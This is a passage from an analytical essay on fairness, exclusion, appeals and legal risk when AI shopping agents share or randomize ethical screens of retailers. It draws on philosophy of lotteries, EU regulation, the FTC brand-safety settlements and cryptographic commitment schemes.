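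Giving firms notice means telling them what they have to do. Lechterman and colleagues consider a boycott without clear goals to be merely vindictive coercion. A shared screen with a published criterion gives firms one standard to meet, while five diverse screens may impose conflicting requirements. A private screen can give adequate notice if its operator keeps the tests secret but discloses the criterion. The operator of a randomized screen can publish every rule it might use and the probability of each.

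Firms' claim to proportionate treatment is the hardest to satisfy. Mills and Saprai describe the concern that many individual refusals to buy can add up to a punishment far greater than the wrong. Lechterman and colleagues would limit the harm to what the boycott needs to achieve its aims. Suppose a retailer has $10 million of sales through agents, could reform its hiring for $4 million and cannot game the screen. A loss of slightly more than $4 million would be enough to make reform worthwhile, so by that standard excluding the retailer from every purchase would go too far.

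The operator of a shared screen could limit the loss by leaving the retailer out of about 41% of purchases, chosen at random. Five separate operators would find this difficult because none of them controls or can easily see the total penalty. So although a shared screen makes excessive punishment possible, it also makes it easier to prevent. A penalty within the limit may still be out of proportion to the offense. If the retailer's contact gap is very small, $4 million may be too much to take, even though nothing less would make the retailer reform.

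### When one mistake closes every door

Hedden and Raghavan call exclusion the most prominent objection to monoculture. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman developed it for decisions such as hiring and lending. They argue that an employer who rejects a good candidate for an arbitrary reason, such as their shoelaces, usually doesn't wrong the candidate, because employers have no general duty to choose well. But if a whole sector uses the same algorithm, every employer makes the same mistake, and the candidate loses a large share of life's opportunities. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a sensible rule may not be justified if the harm is great enough.

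In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this kind of harm as the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. In their tests, algorithms trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but building algorithms on the same general-purpose AI model had mixed effects.

Suppose there are 100 blameless retailers, and that any screen wrongly fails 10% of them. They could all face one shared screen, or five independent ones that each control a fifth of their sales:

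| Share of sales wrongly lost | One shared screen | Five independent screens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 retailers | 59 retailers |
| One-fifth | 0 | 33 |
| Two-fifths | 0 | 7 |
| Three-fifths or four-fifths | 0 | 1 |
| All | 10 | Almost none |

The retailers lose a tenth of their combined sales in both cases. The shared screen puts the whole loss on ten of them, while the independent screens spread it over 41. On Bommasani and colleagues' measure, the independent screens score 1 and the shared screen scores 10,000, because a retailer's chance of failing all five independent screens is 1 in 100,000. Spreading the loss seems fairer, since most firms can survive losing a fifth of their sales through agents but some couldn't survive losing all those sales.

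The example covers only mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some people deserve rejection everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. Likewise, if a retailer discriminates in hiring, every accurate screen for hiring discrimination should reject it.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't leave more people without jobs. In one of their examples, two employers take turns to hire one person each from three candidates. If the employers share a ranking, a given candidate comes last, and gets no job, in two of the six possible rankings. If each employer has its own ranking, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The chance is one in three either way, because two jobs for three people always leave one person out, though monoculture can change who that is.

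Hedden and Raghavan concede that the answer changes if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed mark. A candidate then has a better chance under polyculture, because any one of several algorithms might pass them. But they object that this assumes polyculture creates more jobs, which there is little reason to expect.

A pass-or-fail ethical screen is much closer to the fixed mark, because an agent that excludes firms below a certain grade has no quota of firms to approve. Five different screens can together approve more kettle makers than one screen does, even if nobody buys more kettles, so the objection about extra jobs doesn't apply.

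The reply would fail even if the number of places were fixed. Suppose five agents each recommend the three most ethical sellers. If they share a ranking, they all recommend the same three, but if their rankings differ, they could recommend up to 15 different sellers. A candidate who takes a job leaves the market, which gives the runner-up a chance, but a seller can fill a place on every agent's list at once. So monoculture can shut out more firms in shopping even though it doesn't shut out more people in Hedden and Raghavan's model of hiring.

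On the other hand, firms usually have less at stake than job candidates. Creel and Hellman consider exclusion less serious when the opportunity matters less, and losing sales through agents will barely affect a large chain while agents complete so few online purchases. But the owner of a small online shop that depends on agents is more like a candidate whom every employer rejects.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture may make discrimination and similar problems easier to find and fix, because outcomes depend directly on one algorithm. In the example, ten retailers would have the same complaint against one operator, whereas 41 retailers would have complaints spread across five operators.

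### Two firms with the same record

As a remedy, Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision, so that a person doesn't face the same model's mistakes everywhere. But a random draw can also give different results to firms that deserve the same treatment. Suppose two retailers both have a contact gap of 8%, and the operator randomly draws a separate cutoff for each, between 5% and 15%. If the cutoffs are 11% and 6%, the first retailer passes and the second fails.

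The philosopher John Broome has an influential account of when such a draw is fair. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, on this account, a person has a claim to something if others owe it to that person, and fairness means treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither, which would be a terrible waste. A lottery is second best, since only one patient gets the kidney but both have the same chance of getting it.

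A retailer has no claim to customers, but it may have a claim to pass if it meets the standard an operator has announced. Here the two retailers' claims are equal. But approval isn't scarce like a kidney, and the operator can satisfy both claims by passing both retailers, so Broome's argument doesn't justify failing one of them. The operator could still defend the draw by arguing that it discourages gaming, since Broome treats fairness as one good among others, which can outweigh it. But the operator would then be admitting that the draw is somewhat unfair to the retailer that fails.

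The unfairness nearly disappears if the operator makes a new draw for every purchase, because both retailers then keep about 70% of their sales. Quarterly draws give the retailers equal chances but could easily leave one with all its sales and the other with half.

Lotteries are easier to defend when there is real scarcity. An operator that can run only 100 audits must choose which firms to burden, and a list of three recommendations has only three places. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend Broome's theory to algorithms that fill such places. Firms with stronger claims should get a better chance, but those with weaker claims should still get some. If three sellers with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 compete for one place, a lottery weighted by score gives them chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, whereas an ordinary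 ranking would always give the place to the top seller.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when someone with a tiny claim beats someone with a huge one. Jain and colleagues therefore also consider partial lotteries, which give some places to the strongest candidates and draw lots for the rest among candidates near the cutoff. In one simulation with four candidates for every place, they assigned half of the places by lot. The expected quality of those chosen fell by about 2%, but with three or more decision-makers, the share of candidates whom every decision-maker rejected fell by over 20%.

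They also suggest using lotteries when an algorithm's predictions are uncertain. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of Swiss unemployment data to choose who should get help finding work. People selected by every version got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, the lottery assigned 32% of the places, but the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. An operator could train several versions of a grading model and fill its list of recommendations in the same way. A retailer selected by only some versions would then appear some of the time, instead of always or never.

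Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery. They suggest that fairness may only require giving the place to whoever has the strongest claim, and they note that Broome offers no real argument against this. They add that even if Broome is right, randomizing can make things worse. If two sellers should have chances of 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger one misses each target by 10 percentage points, while tossing a coin misses each by 40. This is a good reason not to add randomness carelessly, but it doesn't help an operator choose between two retailers with identical records.

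Whether randomizing is fair also depends on the kind of judgment the screen makes. Jain and colleagues think it would be unfair to randomize verdicts in criminal trials, because a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not in comparison with others. Labeling a retailer discriminatory is similar, so the screen's operator should base that label on evidence alone. Picking three sellers from ten that have all passed is more like allocating kidneys, and a lottery can be fair there.

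### The burden on small firms

Many of the costs of satisfying a screen don't depend on how much a firm sells. Suppose it costs $3,000 to document hiring practices for one screen. A shop with $200,000 of sales through agents and a retailer with $10 million would then pay these shares of their sales:

| What the firm has to document | Shop | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| One shared screen | 1.5% | 0.03% |
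| Five screens that accept the same file | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Five screens that each need their own file | 7.5% | 0.15% |

These costs are invented, but any fixed cost weighs 50 times as heavily on the shop as on the larger retailer. If the shop's profit margin is 5%, documenting its hiring for all five screens would cost more than the shop earns from those sales. It might prepare for only one or two screens and lose the customers whose agents use the others, even though it hires fairly. The larger retailer could prepare for all five and would then face less competition. Students who can prepare for both exams have the same advantage in Hedden and Raghavan's college example.

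Secret criteria add guesswork. If the shop thinks a screen might check hiring, pay or promotion but can't find out which, it has to document all three to be safe. At $3,000 each, that comes to 4.5% of its sales, and two-thirds of the money is wasted if the screen checks only one. If the shop prepares only one file instead, it has a two-in-three chance of preparing the wrong one.

Independent audits spare firms the paperwork, but they work less well for small employers. Under Kline and colleagues' plan of eight applications per vacancy, a shop with five vacancies would get 40 applications instead of 1,000, so the margin of error on its gap in contact rates between groups of applicants would be about five times as large. The audit would also take up more of the shop's time. If each vacancy normally attracts ten applicants, eight fictitious ones would nearly double the number of applications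 the owner has to read.

The operator therefore has to decide how to treat firms it has little evidence about. If it fails only firms with strong evidence against them, most small shops will pass, including some that discriminate. If it passes only firms with strong evidence in their favor, it will exclude nearly all small shops, even if they hire fairly. The lenient rule seems fairer, because a shop can't do much about having only five vacancies.

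## How a firm can contest its exclusion

Even a lenient screen will sometimes fail a firm that deserves to pass. To contest the verdict, the firm has to:

1. learn that agents are excluding it
2. get the reasons
3. see enough of the evidence to find the mistake
4. put its case to someone who had no part in the original decision
5. have the correction reach every agent that used the verdict.

The last step, which is easy to overlook, is getting the correction to the agents that use the grades. If an agent's developer saved a copy of the grades in March and the firm's grade is corrected in June, the agent will keep using the old grade until the developer updates that copy. The operator therefore needs a list of everyone who receives its grades, so that it can send them corrections. The list won't help if an AI model picked up the incorrect grade from a news article.

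### One mistake under each design

Suppose a retailer contacts white applicants 8% more often than Black applicants, and an operator fails firms with gaps above 10%, so the retailer should pass. But a third of the applications in the operator's file on the retailer went to another retailer with a similar name and a much worse record, so the operator measures the gap as 13% and fails the first retailer.

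If every agent uses this screen, the retailer loses its $10 million of sales through agents, but one successful appeal wins them all back. With five separate screens, the damage depends on where the mistake happened. If one operator mixed up the files, the retailer loses $2 million and again needs one appeal. If all five operators bought the faulty audit from the same supplier, it has to appeal five times. Suppose each appeal costs $50,000 and has an 80% chance of success, whatever happens in the others:

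| | One shared screen | Five screens using the same faulty audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of appealing | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Sales restored, on average | $8m | $8m |
| Chance of restoring all the sales | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of restoring none | 20% | 0.03% |

Five appeals protect the retailer from losing everything because of one bad reviewer, but a small shop may not be able to afford them. If we again treat sales as pure profit, a shop with $200,000 of sales through agents would recover $160,000 on average by appealing the shared verdict. Each of five separate appeals would recover only $32,000, which is less than the appeal costs, so the shop would not file any of them. Operators that buy the same audit could prevent this by accepting any correction the supplier makes.

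A private screen may stop the retailer at the first step, because it can't tell whether its products disappeared from agents' suggestions because of the screen, a high price or a blocked checkout. Even if the operator admits that hiring is the reason, the retailer needs to know its score and the cutoff. Otherwise, it can't tell whether to appeal because the operator wrongly measured its gap as 13%, or reform its hiring because the operator correctly measured the gap as 8% and set a cutoff of 5%.

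With a randomized screen, the retailer may mistake an error in its record for bad luck. Suppose the operator draws a whole-number cutoff from 5% to 14% each quarter and publishes the odds. With its true gap of 8%, the retailer would fail in 30% of quarters, but with a recorded gap of 13% it fails in 80%. If the retailer initially puts the chance of such an error at 10%, one failure raises that to only 23%. Four failures in a row raise it to 85%, but by then the retailer has lost a year of sales. The operator can avoid this by telling the retailer both its recorded gap and the cutoff. The retailer can then dispute the 13%, whatever cutoff was drawn.

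Appeals are harder to design when the records are correct and the firm failed by chance. Suppose an audit reaches the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and every firm that fails can have a second one. A deserving firm then has only a 4% chance of failing both, but an undeserving firm has a 36% chance of passing at least one. If the operator instead adds the new applications to the old ones and recalculates the gap, fewer undeserving firms will pass on appeal, but fewer deserving ones will too.

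### What EU law offers

The EU's platform-to-business regulation (Regulation 2019/1150) covers several of these steps for firms that sell through online marketplaces. A platform that restricts a seller's products has to give its reasons, including the specific facts behind the decision, by the time the restriction takes effect. The regulation's preamble treats lowering a product's ranking as a possible restriction. The seller can use the platform's free complaints process or go to a mediator. Small platforms don't have to offer either, so a market with many small screen operators could leave firms with fewer rights than a market with one large operator.

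Platforms must also explain the main parameters behind their rankings and why those parameters matter more than others. They don't have to reveal their algorithms or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. An operator could use this exception to keep its fictitious job applications secret, but it would struggle to justify concealing that a firm's hiring affects its ranking.

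Whether the regulation covers an AI agent depends on how the agent finds its products. The rules on reasons and complaints apply to services that have contracts with their sellers, so they should cover an agent run by a marketplace where the retailer has an account, and probably one whose developer signs up shops for its own checkout. An agent that only reads the open web has no contract with the retailer, but it might count as a search engine if it searches more or less the whole web. A search engine doesn't have to run a complaints process, but it must publish its main ranking parameters. If it demotes or removes a website because of a third party's notice, it must also let the site's owner inspect that notice.

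These rights may not last. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because it considered much of the text redundant under newer EU laws on digital services and markets. Some provisions would stay in force for a transitional period.

The EU also regulates firms that sell ESG ratings. Under Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, a ratings provider must notify a company before issuing its first rating of that company, so that the company can point out factual errors. The provider must also tell rated companies more about its methods and data than it tells the public. Companies can complain about the data, how the provider applied its method or whether the rating represents them fairly. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, supervises the providers but may not interfere with the content of their ratings.

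With advance notice, the retailer could have caught the mix-up before it lost any sales. But lawmakers wrote this regulation mainly for ratings that investors use. It might cover a hiring grade that a European ratings firm publishes, but probably not a score that an AI company calculates for its own agent and shows to nobody else.

| What the retailer needs | Platform regulation, if the agent has a contract with it | ESG ratings regulation, if the grade is covered |
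|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the restriction starts | Before the first rating |
| Reasons | The specific facts and the rule it broke | Information about methods and data |
| Evidence | Limited by the manipulation exception | Enough to point out factual errors, in principle |
| Independent decision | Internal complaint or mediation | Complaint to the provider |
| Correction by every agent | Not required | Not required |

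### The American fight over "brand safety"

In the United States, the closest legal dispute over a shared screen is in advertising. Agencies buy space on websites for their clients and use "brand safety" rules to keep ads away from content such as pornography or terrorist material. In April 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and eight states accused the largest agency groups of illegally agreeing on a common set of rules.

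The FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) alleges that six groups, which handled about 52% of US media billings in 2023, began coordinating in 2018. Through a trade association, they published a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content that no advertiser should support. A separate framework graded other content by risk and let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept. The groups then worked with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a body set up by the World Federation of Advertisers, which added "misinformation" to the floor in June 2022.

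The FTC argues that the agencies would otherwise have competed by offering clients different balances of safety, reach and cost. The common floor saved each agency the expense of working out its own rules, and none had to fear losing clients to a rival with looser rules. The main attraction of a shared ethical screen is also that it pools the cost of research, which a competition regulator may not see as a benefit.

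The complaint also alleges that the floor cost conservative publishers advertising revenue, and that GARM's leader suggested including "willfully misleading" content with the website Breitbart in mind. If that is true, GARM shaped a general rule to catch a particular publisher. An appeal that considered only whether the rule had been misapplied would not give a firm in Breitbart's position a fair hearing, because the firm would be objecting to how the rule was made.

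No trial has tested these allegations. Omnicom and IPG accepted an FTC order in September 2025 as part of a settlement over their merger. According to the FTC, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled in April 2026, Havas, the last of the six, settled later, and a court approved all four orders. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media agency, states that WPP neither admits nor denies the allegations and that the court decided no issue of fact or law.

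The order forbids WPP's agency to:

- agree with rival agencies to restrict business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary
- steer clients' spending on its own initiative according to publishers' political views, their commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, or their adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party
- offer one client's exclusion list to another client if the list rests on any of those grounds.

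The agency may still use such a list when a client expressly asks for it. The order lasts ten years, with a monitor for the first five. The agency must also report how often publishers appear on clients' political exclusion lists. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) contains the same prohibitions.

These terms go well beyond a ban on collusion. An agency that had never spoken to a rival would still break the order if it chose a ratings provider by itself and used the provider's journalistic standards to decide where its clients' ads went.

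### Replies from a ratings firm and a consumer group

NewsGuard is the provider with the most to lose. It rates news websites on nine published criteria and sells the ratings to advertisers, AI developers and others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). In MediaPost's *FTC*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive replied that its ratings are nonpartisan and that it doesn't work with the agencies that settled in April. The FTC's complaint quotes a 2022 message in which Publicis told other agencies it would advise its clients that NewsGuard could help them avoid misinformation sites, but the message doesn't establish that Publicis and NewsGuard worked together in 2026.

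NewsGuard also accuses the FTC of acting for a publisher that disliked its score. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* reports that the first draft of the Omnicom order had no ban on third-party news ratings. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, then submitted a 14-page comment asking the FTC to make the order cover NewsGuard. This doesn't prove that the comment led the FTC to add the ban, but it suggests that a firm with a bad grade may find it more useful to lobby the government than to argue with its graders. FIRE, the free-speech group that represents NewsGuard, says that low-scoring sites across the political spectrum have objected to their ratings.

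NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, claiming that the agency was retaliating against it for protected speech. The FTC replied that NewsGuard had shown neither an action that would deter an ordinary person from speaking nor a causal link to its speech. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's documents in April, after NewsGuard had produced more than 41,000 pages. A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (Perlman, 2026) reports that NewsGuard appealed and that an appeals court heard the case in October. No court has yet decided whether the FTC retaliated.

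Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* criticizes the earlier order on different grounds. The consumer group argues that advertisers, not agencies, decide where their ads run, and that the FTC had little concrete evidence of a coordinated boycott. It expects the order to push more of the research onto advertisers. It wrote this before the FTC published the 2026 complaint, which quotes agencies' messages extensively, so its point about evidence may apply less to the later cases. Its point about research also applies to shopping, because few shoppers would use an ethical screen if agents could apply one only when the shopper supplied the list of firms to avoid.

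### X's lawsuit

Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, also sued over the alleged boycott, but it sued the World Federation of Advertisers and individual advertisers, including Mars, CVS and Lego. X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in late 2022 and that dozens of others cut their spending. The companies replied that each had made its own decision (Scarcella, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*).

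Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on March 26, 2026, without deciding who was right about that. She ruled that X's claims would fail even if its allegations were true, because X had not suffered the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* gives two reasons for her ruling. X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help a competing social media company take over the market. It also had not alleged that the advertisers, who had "merely decided that they would not buy from X", tried to stop anyone else from buying ads there.

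The judge also rejected the idea that GARM was a middleman between X and its customers. Extracts in Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* describe GARM as equivalent to the advertisers. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reports that a similar suit by the video platform Rumble also failed, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong place.

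X has appealed. In *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, the American Antitrust Institute argues that the judge confused the question of whether the boycott harmed competition with the question of whether X's losses are of a kind that a private company can sue over. The institute thinks X adequately alleged such losses, but takes no position on whether X should win. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, goes further in X's favor, arguing that buyers who negotiate jointly with a trading partner harm that partner directly.

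### What this means for agreed and independent screens

Shoppers who choose their own screens face the least legal risk. Even the FTC's orders let clients decide whom to avoid, and for now Judge Boyle's ruling protects buyers who make that choice for their own needs.

AI companies face more legal risk than advertisers because they are more like the agencies, selecting products for other people and competing with one another for users. If several of them agreed to exclude the same retailers, a regulator could make much the same argument that the FTC made about the Brand Safety Floor. It would have a harder case if each company had separately decided to buy the same hiring grades, because there would be no agreement between competitors. The agencies' settlements ban them from choosing such ratings for themselves, but those terms do not bind AI companies.

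This complicates some of the designs discussed earlier, because operators that build an ensemble together, or agree on the odds of a random draw, would have to cooperate on which firms to exclude. An agreement to pass on factual corrections seems safer, because each operator would still decide for itself what the corrected facts mean.

The cases also concern news publishers and politics, so they may have little bearing on a screen for hiring discrimination. But the settlements cover publishers' commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. An operator that measures discrimination against applicants would do well to keep that separate from whether a firm has a diversity program, which is a more politically contested criterion.

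### Hearing appeals without revealing the tests

The retailer could find the mix-up most easily by comparing the operator's list of fictitious applications with its own records. But the list would also help the retailer recognize the next audit, so the operator has good reason to keep it secret. There are several ways to give the retailer some of what it needs.

The simplest way to let a retailer contest its exclusion is to publish the standard and give the retailer a summary of its results, without the applications. The summary might state the recorded gap, the number of applications and the states they went to. If 300 of 900 applications went to stores in Ohio and the retailer has no stores there, it can easily see that another retailer's results were recorded as its own. The summary would not expose this mistake if the two retailers operate in the same states.

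The operator can also release the applications after an audit ends. Kline and colleagues used each applicant's details only once per firm, so a firm could not directly identify new applications from old ones. It could still study the old ones for patterns, such as a particular style of résumé, and the operator would then have to change those patterns.

If the retailer is honest but has to wait six months for the applications, it loses $5 million in the meantime. The operator could suspend the penalty during appeals, but this would encourage firms that deserve the penalty to appeal just to gain time. The French meat producers that sued Yuka gained about two years, although they lost in the end. As a compromise, the operator could suspend the penalty only when the summary or the firm's own records point to a specific error.

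A confidential reviewer can work faster. The reviewer matches the operator's applications to the retailer's recruitment records and reports only whether the grade is right. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, the retailer should not choose or directly pay the reviewer. Neither should the operator, since the reviewer may have to tell it that its audit was careless.

Under this arrangement, the retailer can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen. The reviewer might not realize that another retailer has a similar name, while the retailer would spot the problem at once. The retailer should therefore support its account of what went wrong with further information, including a full list of its stores, job vacancies and trading names. A shared screen helps because a reviewer who handles every appeal is more likely to notice that the operator keeps confusing firms with similar names.

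### Proving that a draw was honest

A reviewer can check past records, but a firm that fails a randomized screen may suspect that the operator picked the result. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes cryptographic commitments to address this suspicion. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The operator can't change the contents after sealing it, and nobody else can read them until the operator opens it.

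For the quarterly cutoff, it could work like this:

1. Before the quarter starts, the operator picks a secret digit for the retailer, say 7. It writes this down with the rule for turning digits into cutoffs and a long random string.
2. It runs the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. With a secure hash function, it is practically impossible to find another text that gives the same code. The random string stops outsiders from finding the digit by trying all ten.
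3. On a date announced in advance, a public lottery that the operator doesn't control draws another digit, say 6.
4. The operator adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the total. Here 7 + 6 = 13, which gives 3.
5. The rule adds that digit to 5%, so the cutoff is 8%.
6. After the quarter, the operator publishes the original text, including the random string. Anyone can run it through the same hash function, compare the code with the published one and repeat the addition.

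The operator can't control the cutoff because it has to choose its digit before the lottery, and a fair lottery makes all ten cutoffs equally likely whatever digit it picks. Even after the lottery, the retailer can't work out the cutoff because it doesn't know the secret digit. The operator can keep the cutoff secret for the whole quarter if it wants to discourage gaming.

The operator could still cheat by publishing several codes for a firm and later opening whichever one suited it, or by refusing to open any. The rules therefore need to allow only one code per firm each quarter and treat a refusal to open it as a pass for the firm.

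Opening the envelope also reveals the rule, which an operator with a private screen may want to keep secret. Kroll and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The operator could prove, without publishing the rule, that it applied the rule it had committed to and that this rule produced the verdict from the recorded data. The retailer would then know that the operator hadn't invented a special rule for it, but it still wouldn't know how to pass next time.

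In the example, the retailer should have passed, because its true gap is 8% and so is the cutoff. It failed because the operator recorded its gap as 13%, and an honest draw can't fix that. The commitment also can't show that the rule was fair or that agents followed the verdict. An operator could commit to a rule that fails every small shop, and an agent could leave out a retailer that had passed.

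The operator can extend the method to its data by publishing a code for each audit file as soon as the audit ends. The code wouldn't reveal whose applications were in the file, but it would stop the operator from quietly changing the file after a complaint. A confidential reviewer could then be sure they were examining the same 900 applications that produced the grade, including the 300 that went to the wrong retailer.
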